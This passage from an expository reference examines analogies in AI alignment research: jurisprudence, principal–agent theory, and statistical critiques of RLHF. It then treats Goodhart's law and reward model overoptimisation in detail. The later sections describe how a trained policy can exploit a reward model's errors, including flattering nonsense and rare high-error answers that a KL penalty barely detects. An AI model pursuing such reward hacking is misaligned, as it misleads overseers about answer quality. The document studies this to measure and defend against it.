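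Zahar's and Worrall's account seems better in principle, but it is hard to apply to analogies because they can be adjusted in so many ways. Someone who already knows an experiment's result can choose the source, decide which of its features correspond to which features of the target, and leave out the rest. Outsiders can seldom tell whether knowing the result guided those choices. A dated statement made before the experiment is an easy way to show that it did not.

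### Equations that travel

Some borrowings carry mathematics with them, and these can predict a great deal. Paul Humphreys, in *Extending Ourselves* (2004), studied equations that scientists use again and again in unrelated fields, which he called computational templates. The Poisson distribution shows how such a template works. If events happen independently and at a steady average rate of λ per period, then the probability of exactly k events in one period is

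$$P(k) = \frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}$$

In 1898 the statistician Ladislaus von Bortkiewicz applied this formula to Prussian cavalrymen killed by horse kicks. His best-known table records 122 deaths in ten army corps over twenty years, or 200 corps-years, so λ = 0.61 deaths per corps-year.

| Deaths in a corps in one year | Corps-years the formula gives | Corps-years recorded |
|---|---|---|
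| 0 | 109 | 109 |
| 1 | 66 | 65 |
| 2 | 20 | 22 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

Twelve years later Ernest Rutherford and Hans Geiger found that the same formula fits the number of particles emitted by a radioactive source in a short interval. The formula works in both cases because both meet its two assumptions, not because horses resemble atoms. If one kick had frightened the other horses into kicking, deaths would have come in clusters, and the formula would have predicted too few years with many deaths. For Humphreys, a template's earlier successes therefore don't justify using it in a new field. Its user has to check that the assumptions used to build it hold there too.

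Tarja Knuuttila and Andrea Loettgers argue that when scientists borrow a model from another field, they take over a general idea along with the mathematics. Their main example is the Ising model, which physicists devised to study magnetism. It is a grid of tiny magnets, each of which tends to point the same way as its neighbours. Scientists have since used it for gases and for the spread of opinions, and John Hopfield drew on it in 1982 for a theory of memory. In his network, simple units take the place of the magnets, and each stored memory is a pattern into which the units settle. The network can therefore recover a whole memory from a damaged part of it. Knuuttila and Loettgers say the general idea in all these uses is that many small interactions can produce a pattern in the whole. They call the combination of idea and mathematics a model template. The idea helps scientists see where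 to try the equations, but they still have to check that the equations hold there.

### Can a fluid confirm anything about a black hole?

Sometimes nobody can check the target. Stephen Hawking calculated in 1974 that black holes give off faint heat. A black hole with the mass of the sun would have a temperature of about sixty billionths of a degree above absolute zero. That is far colder than the radiation around it, so astronomers have no realistic hope of detecting its glow.

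In 1981 William Unruh noticed that sound in a moving fluid can obey equations of the same form. Where the fluid begins to flow faster than sound, sound waves beyond that point can't travel back upstream, just as light can't escape from a black hole. Hawking's calculation then implies that this horizon gives off sound waves with a temperature of

$$T = \frac{\hbar}{2\pi k_B}\left|\frac{d(v-c)}{dx}\right|$$

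where v is the speed of the flow, c is the speed of sound, x is distance along the flow, and ħ and k_B are constants of nature. The more abruptly the flow overtakes sound, the higher the temperature. In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported seeing the effect in an extremely cold gas of rubidium atoms.

Radin Dardashti, Karim Thébault and Eric Winsberg argued in 2017 that such an experiment can be evidence that black holes radiate, but only if there are independent reasons to think that the effect doesn't depend on what the system is made of at the smallest scale. Physicists have some theoretical reasons of this kind, since the calculated radiation still appears under many changes to the assumed small-scale physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the three philosophers' work in suggesting that analogy may be the only way to justify some claims about parts of the universe that nobody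 can observe.

Karen Crowther, Niels Linnemann and Christian Wüthrich reply that the argument assumes what it is meant to prove. Steinhauer's experiment can show that the equations are right about the gas. To apply the result to black holes, one must assume that they obey equations of the same form, which is what is in doubt.

Crowther and her colleagues seem right that the experiment adds little by itself. Dardashti and his colleagues are also right that it would add something if physicists had good independent grounds for the shared equations. Alignment researchers are in a similar position when they experiment on today's systems to learn about more capable ones that nobody has built. Their results carry over only as far as the researchers have separate reasons to think the difference in capability doesn't matter.

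### Four questions to ask of a mapping

None of these authors offers a test for comparisons in alignment research. The four questions below are this reference's own synthesis of their work.

1. *What is left without the borrowed words?* Put a neutral label like G0034 in place of each one and see whether a claim, a method or a calculation remains. This is McDermott's remedy, and Lipton and Steinhardt's examples show how often people still need it.
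2. *Did anyone state the consequence before the result?* If not, did the author at least reach it without using the result? Lakatos asked for the former, and Zahar and Worrall for the latter.
3. *Would a rival account expect otherwise?* If every plausible view implies the same outcome, that outcome can't favour the analogy. The question follows Musgrave's account of novelty, and the experiment on batch normalisation shows what asking it can achieve.
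4. *Does the author name the relevant differences?* These are the ones that would break a step in the inference, as Bartha's model requires, or an assumption behind the mathematics, as Humphreys warns. The dispute over black holes is about whether one difference of this kind matters.

A mapping doesn't have to do well on every question. A new proposal, for instance, shouldn't be faulted for having no results yet. But if nothing is left once the borrowed words are removed, the mapping only renames a known method, and the other questions don't apply.

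A new name for a known method can still be useful. It can unify results that people had treated as unrelated, or lead them to a tool they didn't know existed. In 1994 the medical researcher Mary Tai published a formula for the area under a curve of blood sugar over time. The formula divides the area into strips with straight sloping tops and adds them up. Other researchers wrote to the journal to point out that this is the trapezoidal rule, which students learn in a first calculus course.

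Tai's formula gives the same results under its old name, the trapezoidal rule, but a doctor who knows that name can look up what mathematicians have proved about it. For example, the formula underestimates the area around a peak in blood sugar, because straight lines between points on the curve lie below it there. On a smooth curve, taking samples twice as often cuts the error to about a quarter.

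So the objection is right about names that lead to results like these, because they give people a consequence to use. Lipton and Steinhardt also make a weaker concession, that a loose term can express an aspiration or unite several meanings under one heading, as "artificial intelligence" does in the name of a university department. But such a term causes problems in a technical argument, where it has to mean one thing.

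### Alignment as jurisprudence

Nicholas Caputo argues in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2025) that judges and AI systems face the same problem. Both have to apply general language to cases its writers didn't foresee, and other people want to constrain how they do it.

The most detailed part of the mapping uses the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's two-stage account of judging. A judge first finds the interpretations that fit past decisions, then chooses the one that shows the law in its best moral light. Caputo compares the first stage, fit, with pretraining, in which a language model learns patterns from an enormous amount of text. He compares the second, which Dworkin called justification, with Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic in which a model judges answers against written principles and developers use its judgements for training.

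| Law (source) | AI (target) |
|---|---|
| past decisions | training data |
| fit with past decisions | pretraining |
| justification by moral principles | training on written principles |
| each ruling can guide later judges | ? |

Caputo himself notes one difference, which is that Dworkin's judge rejects any interpretation that states no principle of justice, even if it fits the precedents, whereas a model in pretraining applies no such filter. Another difference, shown in the last row of the table, is that a ruling can become a precedent as soon as the court gives it, but a chatbot's answer to one person does not affect its later answers to others unless developers train on it or store it. Caputo's proposals would in effect add a way for earlier answers to affect later ones.

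His first main proposal is that developers add higher principles that settle conflicts among the others, such as one that puts a minority's basic rights above respect for majority opinion. His second is that they attach decided cases to each principle, because it is hard to predict what a model told to be "just" will do in a new situation. Ordinary people would decide the cases and give their reasons.

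Without the legal vocabulary, this means "rank the principles and illustrate them with examples". That is a specific method, though an engineer might have thought of it without reading Dworkin. Caputo says experiments are needed to find out which of his suggestions would improve alignment. A fair experiment would need a control, because extra examples of any kind might help. Developers could train one copy of a model with ranked principles and decided cases, and another with an unranked list of principles and the same number of ordinary examples. They could then ask people to predict what each copy will do when principles conflict. If people predict both equally well, the legal structure has not made the model more predictable.

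Caputo also draws on a more distinctive idea from another legal scholar, Cass Sunstein, who holds that people who disagree about fundamental principles can often agree about a particular case, each for their own reasons. If this holds for AI, a developer who asks people from different backgrounds about specific answers should find more agreement than one who asks about general values. LaCroix (2026) gives a reason to expect the reverse in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, arguing that any values all people share must be very abstract, like justice or welfare, because people's specific preferences conflict. A survey could test both expectations by asking the same people about specific answers and general values. The result would matter to anyone collecting human judgements for training, whatever they think of Dworkin.

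### Alignment as a principal–agent problem

LaCroix's own mapping comes from economics. In a principal–agent problem, one person (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent), who may have different aims or know things that the principal doesn't. For example, an employer can't watch an employee all day or be sure of an applicant's abilities before hiring. LaCroix treats a human as the principal and an AI system as the agent, and finds three ways things can go wrong: the system's objective may not capture what people want, people may be unable to see or check what the system does, and the people concerned may want different things.

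LaCroix notes a difference between principal–agent problems in economics and in AI. In economic theory, conflicting aims are neither necessary nor sufficient for the problem. If the employer can see everything, a well-designed contract can in principle get a selfish employee to do the job, and hidden information can cause trouble even when both want the same thing. An AI system, LaCroix says, has no values of its own before people give it an objective. But nobody can specify an objective completely, and with AI the faulty objective is enough to cause the problem.

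This difference weakens the analogy more than he allows. Much of the economics of agency is about payment, including how large a bonus to offer and how much risk an employee will bear before looking for another job. Those results are the most precise part of the theory, but they depend on an agent who wants the money and could leave, so they don't apply to an AI system that neither wants money nor can leave.

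Three plain questions express what does carry over: does the score measure what people want, can they check the system, and which people count? They make a good checklist, as LaCroix's example of predictive policing shows. Developers train such systems on arrest records, which reflect where police have been at least as much as where crime happens. The system sends more police to the same districts, where they make more arrests, and the new records seem to confirm the forecast. The residents, whom this harms, have the least power to correct it. Someone who asked only whether the score was accurate would miss this. LaCroix presents the paper mainly as a framework for organising existing work, and it succeeds as one.

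His scaling hypothesis is closer to a prediction. He proposes that alignment gets harder as systems become more general, as people use them in more settings and as they affect a wider range of people. He contrasts such systems with AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes and was comparatively easy to align because its task was narrow.

Part of this hypothesis could hardly fail. If Aᵢ is the set of behaviours that person i accepts, then the behaviours that everyone accepts form the intersection

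$$A_1 \cap A_2 \cap \dots \cap A_n$$

and adding another person can shrink this set or leave it alone, but can never enlarge it. The part about generality is riskier. A rival view is that more general models are easier to align because they are better at working out what people mean. To compare the two views, researchers could keep the users fixed, vary only the range of tasks a model can do, and measure how often it does something those users reject.

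LaCroix argues that for sufficiently complex objectives nobody can measure degrees of misalignment, even in principle, because a reliable measure of the gap between a score and the true goal would already give us a better score. If he is right, nobody can test whether alignment gets harder in the cases he cares about most. But his argument seems too strong, because people can often recognise a bad result without being able to write down a formula for a good one, and counting bad results would give a rough measure of misalignment.

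*Learning from Learning Machines* (2020), an earlier paper by LaCroix and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, makes a riskier claim. LaCroix and Bengio reason from AI to economics, starting from the fact that an optimiser under fixed rules tends to end up at the limit of what the rules allow. Suppose a firm earns 3x + 2y from two products, and the law requires x ≤ 4 and x + y ≤ 6. Its best choice is x = 4 and y = 2, which is at both limits, so a small mistake in either law leads directly to harm. They add that neural networks, which learn from examples, have done far better than hand-written rules at tasks people can't reduce to rules. They conclude by analogy that broad legal principles may control corporations better than detailed regulations.

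They call this conclusion their "hypothetical analogy", the encyclopedia's term for the open feature that an argument tries to carry over. The conclusion could be wrong. Many lawyers would expect vague principles to give a determined company more room to evade them, and one could test this by comparing industries under the two kinds of regulation. One step in the argument is also weak, because a neural network may learn its task from millions of examples, while a court applying a new principle has only a handful of cases.

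### The statistical case against learning from behaviour

Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, treat alignment as a problem of estimation. They describe it as adjusting a model's parameters θ in view of the distance between the model and some target ω, for example by finding

$$\min_{\theta}\,\lVert f(\theta) - g(\omega)\rVert$$

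where f and g put the two in a form that allows a comparison. They call alignment empirical when ω is observed human behaviour, and prescriptive when it is a set of principles that people have laid down in advance. They object mainly to empirical alignment before deployment, which includes RLHF.

Survey statisticians have listed many ways in which observed behaviour misleads, and most apply whenever developers learn from human judgements. The people who give feedback may differ from the people the system will serve. Some refuse to answer, some tend to agree with whatever they read, and some favour the first option on a list. The model's earlier answers may also have changed their preferences.

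More data doesn't correct such errors. Suppose half of all users would prefer answer A, but 70% of the available raters do. A random sample of 100 of these raters will give a figure near 70%, with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. A sample of a million will reduce the standard error to about 0.05 points, but the estimate will still be about 20 points too high.

Here the borrowed theory still has content without its vocabulary, because alignment from human feedback does involve drawing a sample and estimating from it. It also implies a testable prediction. Developers could train reward models on larger and larger samples from their usual raters and compare each model's judgements with those of a representative sample of users. Rodemann and colleagues' argument implies that the gap will level off above zero, whereas it would be expected to keep shrinking if the main problem were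 a shortage of data.

The experiment they do report is less relevant. It compared two methods of choosing each next word in text from GPT2-XL, an early language model. DoubleExp scored higher than contrastive search on likeness to human writing (87.2 to 82.8), but lower on a measure that rewards text for following from the prompt without repeating itself (82.2 to 89.7). Among human judges, 66% found the text from contrastive search more coherent, and about 60% found it more fluent.

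This is decent evidence that resemblance to human writing is a poor guide to quality, at least for these two methods. It doesn't show that learning from human preferences is a mistake, because observed human preferences decided which method won, and RLHF learns from comparisons of that kind. The choice of method also came after training, when Rodemann and colleagues recommend empirical alignment, so the result counts against a version of what they recommend.

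The positive proposal from Rodemann and colleagues is easier to assess. People often choose A over B, B over C and C over A, even though they accept on reflection that preferences shouldn't form a circle. A system that copies their choices will copy this inconsistency too. After a person chooses A over B and B over C, the proposed procedure infers that they prefer A to C without asking. This saves questions and rules out circles, but it relies on the early answers. If the person chose A over B by mistake, the procedure will draw further conclusions from the mistake and never ask the question that might have exposed it. An experimenter could find out how often this happens by asking the omitted questions afterwards, once people have had time to think.

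## Does treating Goodhart's law as overfitting predict anything?

A reward model can mislead because its raters are a biased sample. Even if the raters were perfectly representative, its score could follow what people want quite closely until a system is trained to raise it, and then stop following it.

In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it to control events. The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Developers of language models can't easily avoid this risk. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains that they use the proxy rewards of RLHF because people have to check an answer carefully to judge how helpful or accurate it is.

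A measure can go bad in several ways. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018):

- *Regressional.* The proxy equals the goal plus noise, so whoever picks the highest score partly picks lucky noise.
- *Extremal.* The proxy and the goal go together in the ordinary range but part company at the extremes. Longer answers may be better among answers of ordinary length, but not among answers of twenty pages.
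- *Causal.* The proxy accompanies the goal without producing it. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't add information.
- *Adversarial.* Somebody who knows the proxy manipulates it on purpose.

### The mapping and its remedies

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher, connected Goodhart's law with overfitting in a blog post, *Too much efficiency makes everything worse* (2022). In his account, a model's score on its training examples is a proxy for its score on new ones, and the training score can keep improving after the score on new examples has started to get worse.

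Sohl-Dickstein thought this happens wherever people become very efficient at raising a proxy. He called it the strong version of Goodhart's law, in which the thing people care about gets worse rather than merely levelling off. For example, schools that concentrate on standardised tests teach pupils to answer test questions at the expense of the skills the tests are meant to measure. He then applied engineers' remedies for overfitting to such problems.

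- *A better proxy.* Engineers collect training examples that resemble the cases the model will meet. Governments could likewise change laws and incentives to reward what they actually want.
- *Regularisation.* Engineers add a penalty for unusual solutions. Sohl-Dickstein's counterparts include a small charge for every email and a court fee that rises with the square of the number of lawsuits an organisation files.
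- *Noise.* Random disturbances make it harder for a model to fit accidents of the data. Schools could give tests at random times, and stock exchanges could process each trade after a random delay.
- *Early stopping.* Engineers watch the score on held-out examples and end training when it begins to fall. Exchanges could halt trading when prices swing too much.
- *Less capacity.* A small model can't fit every accident. The counterparts are limits on campaign spending or on the size of lobbying groups.
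- *More capacity.* A very large model can also escape the problem.

Sohl-Dickstein demonstrated the last remedy, which is counterintuitive, in a toy experiment. He fitted three models to the same ten points. The model with four adjustable numbers, or parameters, missed some points but drew a smooth curve. The model with ten parameters, just enough to fit every point, went through them all but swung wildly elsewhere. The model with 10,000 parameters also went through every point but stayed smooth. As a social counterpart, he imagined making all information about everyone public so that everybody could trust everybody, though he said he would find this dystopian.

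In the terms of Hesse's tables, the mapping has one source and many possible targets. Two of them are enough to show its structure.

| | Overfitting (source) | Training against a reward model (target) | School exams (target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score that people raise | accuracy on training examples | the reward model's score | exam marks |
| What they want | accuracy on new examples | answers that people want | educated pupils |
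| How the two differ | same measure, different examples | different measures | different measures |
| What adapts to the score | an algorithm | an algorithm | people who know the rules |
| Does early stopping help? | yes | ? | ? |
| Do penalties help? | yes | ? | ? |
| Does noise help? | yes | ? | ? |
| Does changing capacity help? | yes, in either direction | ? | ? |

The positive analogy is that in every column somebody raises one quantity in the hope of raising another, and the two agree at first. The negative analogy is that the columns differ in what separates the two quantities and in what adapts to the score. The question marks are the neutral analogy.

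### One task or two?

Sohl-Dickstein himself noted that his strong version of Goodhart's law goes beyond overfitting. He uses "overfitting" to mean that performance on the proxy becomes better than performance on the goal, which can happen while both are still improving. In the strong version, performance on the goal also gets worse in absolute terms.

Nathan Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), distinguishes more sharply between overfitting and overoptimisation, which means raising a proxy reward so far that the true goal suffers. Overfitting involves two sets of data for one task, while overoptimisation involves two objectives. The model earns higher scores from the reward model on new questions as well as old ones, but those scores don't fully measure what people want. Lambert's examples are long, confident answers that score well without helping anyone,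 and rare words that a model repeats because the reward model overrates them.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, make a similar division using a standard result of learning theory. If L measures a model's error on all the cases it will meet, f̂ is the trained model and f* is the best possible one, then

$$L(\hat f) - L(f^*) = \text{optimisation error} + \text{estimation error} + \text{approximation error}$$

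Optimisation error arises because training stops short of the best fit, and approximation error arises because a model of limited size can't represent every rule. Estimation error arises because the training data are only a sample. Overfitting is part of estimation error and would vanish with unlimited representative data. But L may be the wrong thing to minimise, and none of these three errors measures that.

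Goodhart's law and overfitting are harder to separate in RLHF, because developers also train the reward model on a limited sample. Lambert's book describes an experiment in which Yuntao Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and then trained a policy against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the other. Both halves recorded the same kind of judgement by the same kind of rater, so the experiment compared results on one task across two samples of data, as a test for overfitting does.

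*Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) traces part of overoptimisation to the same cause. Suppose an answer appears in only one comparison and wins it. Its best-fitting reward estimate is then as high as the method allows, although one win is very little evidence. A policy that strongly favours high estimated rewards will favour this answer.

Some overoptimisation is therefore overfitting. The rest comes from mistakes that both halves of the data share, such as a bias toward confident answers, and a held-out reward model can't reveal those. Overfitting is a special case of Goodhart's law in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample, so a remedy for overfitting may not work for Goodhart's law in general. More examples reduce overfitting, for instance, but adding more questions of the same kind to an exam doesn't make it measure curiosity.

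### Measuring the rise and the fall

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, October 2022) reported careful measurements of the effect a few weeks before Sohl-Dickstein's post. Sohl-Dickstein learned of them from Gao after he had published. He can't claim the rise and fall as a prediction, but the measurements bear on his question marks.

Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. Its score, the *gold reward*, represents what people want. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. Each smaller model's score was a proxy reward. Because the gold reward also came from a model, they could measure it at any point while they raised the proxy reward.

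They raised the proxy in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the experimenter keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. A larger n means stronger selection, and the KL divergence from the original policy is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. One of their questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of ten answers by proxy reward was "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. The best of a hundred was about a tornado. It had a much higher proxy reward (0.90 against 0.23) and a gold reward of −0.34. Single questions don't follow a clean trend, and on this one the gold reward recovered at larger n, but the average over many questions does.

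If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the average gain in gold reward under best-of-n sampling follows

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where α and β depend on the reward model. The gain at first rises in proportion to d, and the β term pulls it down later. Setting the slope α − 2βd to zero puts the peak at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β. At twice that distance the whole gain has gone. With invented values α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the peak comes at d = 2, or 4 nats, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. For reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β ln d) fitted better, though it can't hold very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

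Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats of KL divergence, and the formula still held. This was a clear advance prediction, since they fixed the formula before collecting the data that could have refuted it.

However, the prediction came from a formula that Gao and colleagues chose by trying out curves on their measurements. They didn't derive it from a theory of overfitting or from Goodhart's law, and somebody who had never heard of either could have made the same prediction from the same data. The qualitative pattern does extend beyond their set-up. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports similar declines at high KL divergence with direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on people's comparisons without a separate reward model.

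### Why noise alone can't explain the fall

Regressional Goodhart is the most familiar of the four mechanisms and the easiest to analyse. Let the proxy reward of an answer be U = X + Z, where X is the gold reward and Z is independent noise. Suppose X and Z are normally distributed with mean zero and variances σ² and τ², respectively.

1. Let k = σ²/(σ² + τ²), the share of the proxy's variance that comes from the gold reward.
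2. The covariance of X − kU with U is σ² − k(σ² + τ²), which is zero.
3. X − kU and U are jointly normal, and jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent. Knowing U therefore gives no information about X − kU, whose average is zero.
4. So the average gold reward of answers with proxy reward c is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid U = c] = kc$$

Since k is positive, a higher proxy reward always means a higher gold reward on average. If gold reward and noise have equal variance, k is ½, so answers with a proxy reward of 2 have an average gold reward of 1, and answers with a proxy reward of 4 have an average of 2. The proxy's overestimate grows from 1 to 2, but the average gold reward still rises. Gao and colleagues prove nearly the same result for noise of any shape that stays within narrow bounds.

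They observed a fall, so noise of this kind can't be the whole explanation. Sohl-Dickstein had already made this point about the "optimizer's curse", the tendency of the best-looking option to look better than it is. He wrote that the curse explains why the proxy and the goal diverge, but not why performance on the goal gets worse.

Gao and colleagues suspect that extremal Goodhart is the cause. As optimisation goes on, the policy's answers become less like those the reward model was trained on, and the reward model scores them less accurately. To see how this produces a rise and then a fall, suppose a policy writes poor answers 50% of the time, good ones 49% and flattering nonsense 1%.

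| Answer | How often | Gold reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 49% | 1 | 1 |
| Flattering nonsense | 1% | −1 | 2 |

The proxy looks fine on the policy's ordinary answers, where its correlation with the gold reward is 0.83. Best-of-n sampling selects a flattering answer if any of the n is flattering, and otherwise selects a good one if there is one, so the average gold reward is 2(0.99ⁿ) − 0.5ⁿ − 1. This rises from 0.48 at n = 1 to 0.87 at n = 5, then falls to −0.27 at n = 100. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) likewise gives an example in which RLHF lowers the share of acceptable answers even though the reward looks predictive during training.

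### Errors with heavy tails

The derivation assumed normal noise, which almost never takes extreme values. Extreme values are more common in a heavy-tailed distribution, where the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Wealth is distributed this way, so the richest person in a large crowd may own more than everyone else combined. If the error in a score has a heavy enough tail, an enormous score usually results from one extremely large error rather than unusual quality.

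In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) worked out what happens when someone keeps only the options that score above a rising threshold. In the cases below, the error doesn't depend on the goal.

| Goal | Error | Average goal among the options kept |
|---|---|---|
| normal | normal | keeps rising |
| evenly spread from 0 to 1 | exponential | rises, then stays level |
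| evenly spread from 0 to 1 | power law (heavy tail) | rises, then falls back to the average of all options |

Independent noise with a heavy tail can thus make the goal fall, but it can't lower the goal's average below its value before selection. An option of quality g passes a threshold m if its error exceeds m − g, so a better option can pass with a smaller error. Better options are therefore at least as likely to pass as worse ones, and the options that pass are on average at least as good as the whole set. The same argument covers best-of-n sampling. If the gold reward ends up below its starting value, as Gao's formula implies for d greater than α/β, then the error must depend on the gold reward.

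With such a dependence, the result can be much worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero at every level of quality but has a heavier tail for worse options. As selection gets stricter, it favours terrible options, and the selected options' average value on the goal falls without limit.

They also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how strongly past content shapes users' tastes. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the designers' measure had a 0.8 correlation with the true goal. The version with the highest score on the measure, 61,099, scored only 986 on the true goal. The best version available would have scored 56,539 on the true goal.

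El-Mhamdi and Hoang also regard overfitting as a case of Goodhart's law, but they say it isn't clear how to use their results to predict it. One would first have to know the distribution of models that training is likely to produce. So far, neither the mathematics of Goodhart's law nor that of overfitting has provided a theory of the other.

A follow-up, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025), allows the error to depend on the goal. If the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, the goal still rises without limit under selection, even though its correlation with the proxy among the top scorers shrinks to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign. Whenever the goal and error are jointly normal, the average goal at a given proxy score is a straight-line function of that score, so it cannot rise and then fall.

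The result is worse in their heavy-tailed example, where they made large errors tend to go with low values of the goal. Above a high threshold m, the average goal is roughly proportional to 1/m^(b−1), where a larger b means a lighter tail. The average therefore falls towards zero, the lowest possible value, as m rises. Doubling m cuts it to about a quarter if b is 3 and about an eighth if b is 4. The lighter tail does more harm here, so "heavy tails are dangerous" is not a safe rule by itself.

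Developers usually rely on a KL penalty to keep a policy near its starting point, where they trust the reward model most. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty gives no guarantee when the reward model's error is heavy-tailed. Suppose that one in a trillion of the starting policy's answers gets a proxy reward of a million by mistake. A new policy could give such an answer once in 100,000 times and otherwise behave as before. Its average proxy reward would rise by about 10, but its KL divergence from the starting policy would be only about 0.00015 nats. People would see no improvement, because nearly all the answers would be the same as before.

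The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the answer's true value, and that value has no upper limit, then loosening the penalty raises the true value without limit. Kwa and colleagues therefore examined the tails of the rewards from two open reward models. Starling 7B's rewards for 16,000 chatbot-written texts were close to normally distributed. They also searched directly for texts with extreme rewards, and found that a policy producing the highest-reward text 1% of the time would move more than 13 nats from the original model to gain less than 0.03 in reward.

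They measured whole rewards rather than errors, and used different models from Gao's. Still, if reward models' errors are usually light-tailed, independent noise is a poor explanation of the fall Gao and colleagues saw. The remaining candidate is error that depends on the kind of answer, as in extremal Goodhart.

### How much do more comparisons buy?

Gao and colleagues found that more training data for the reward model gives higher gold rewards, but they had no clean formula for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published one in September 2026. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy may spend, the best attainable gain grows roughly as

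$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\ K\}}$$

The proof treats training as a selection problem. It assumes a large stock of answers whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of these answers are relevant to any given question. The gain has two separate limits.

The limit from K uses a standard inequality. For any quantity f, its average under a new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the old policy. Taking f to be t times the reward above average, for any positive t, gives

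$$\text{gain} \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, which gives a limit of σ√(2K). This accounts for the early part of Gao's curve, where the gain grows in proportion to d.

M limits the gain because the policy has no information about answers outside the comparisons, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and on average at most 2pM of these are relevant to the question. At best, the policy picks the highest of about 2pM normal draws, which is expected to exceed the mean by at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

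Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can come close to these limits by taking about √(2M) answers and comparing every pair, which reveals the full ranking. The policy then picks the best relevant answer. When M is large, this gain is smaller than the upper limit by a factor of at most about √2, because the logarithm of √M is half that of M. Both limits also hold when the comparisons contain random mistakes.

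Collecting more comparisons helps only a little. If K is large enough and we ignore constants, going from 1,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the gain by a factor of √(5/3), or about 29%. Another hundredfold increase, to 10 million, adds about 18%. The formula also implies how far to let the policy move. The useful budget K grows like ln M, so a hundred times more comparisons justify about 4.6 more nats.

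Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to supply the gold rewards, and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They applied best-of-n sampling, with n up to 8,192, to 128 new questions and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy reached. For the smallest proxies, a curve of the form a + b√(ln M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Across all sizes, the √(ln M) curve accounted for 97–99% of the variation when the labels contained no mistakes and about 95–96% when they did. An idealised form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, whose best policy has a known formula, gave almost the same results.

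This is strong evidence that gains grow very slowly with data, but weaker evidence that they follow √(ln M). For the smallest proxies, ln M fit about as well (99.0%), and slightly better when the labels contained mistakes. Over this range √(ln M) is nearly linear in ln M, so ten points can hardly distinguish the two. √(ln M) did fit significantly better for the larger proxies with perfect labels.

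The proof assumes that comparisons give information only about the answers they include, but the reward models in the experiment had to score answers to questions outside their training data, so all their success came from generalisation. The theoretical model represents generalisation only through the fixed fraction p. The formula passed a good test, but the mechanism behind it remains an idealisation. The formula also gives an upper limit on the height of the peak and doesn't describe the fall that follows.

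### Which remedies had a test?

Early stopping has the best support. Gao and colleagues found a peak in the gold reward under both methods, so stopping near it gives a better result than continuing. In ordinary machine learning, engineers decide when to stop by checking held-out examples, which cost little. A held-out reward model can detect the part of overoptimisation that is overfitting, as in Bai's experiment, but only fresh human judgements can detect the rest. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance and conclude that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimisation. But Gao's extrapolation shows that someone who can measure the gold reward at modest values of n can make a forecast. If people replace the gold reward model, that measurement becomes expensive and misses whatever they misjudge.

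In Gao's experiments, the policy settled closer to its starting point with a KL penalty, but the gold reward at any given KL divergence was the same as without the penalty, so the penalty worked like early stopping. Someone reasoning from overfitting could have expected this, because penalising large coefficients in linear regression has nearly the same effect as early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend on their training settings.

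The remedies that involve capacity give no definite prediction. Sohl-Dickstein recommends both reducing and increasing it, so a benefit from either would have been consistent with his advice. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found almost no difference in overoptimization. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was about the same. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both policies were far weaker than the models of 2026. Gao and colleagues also caution that their scaling laws may break down once a policy can manipulate its reward model on purpose.

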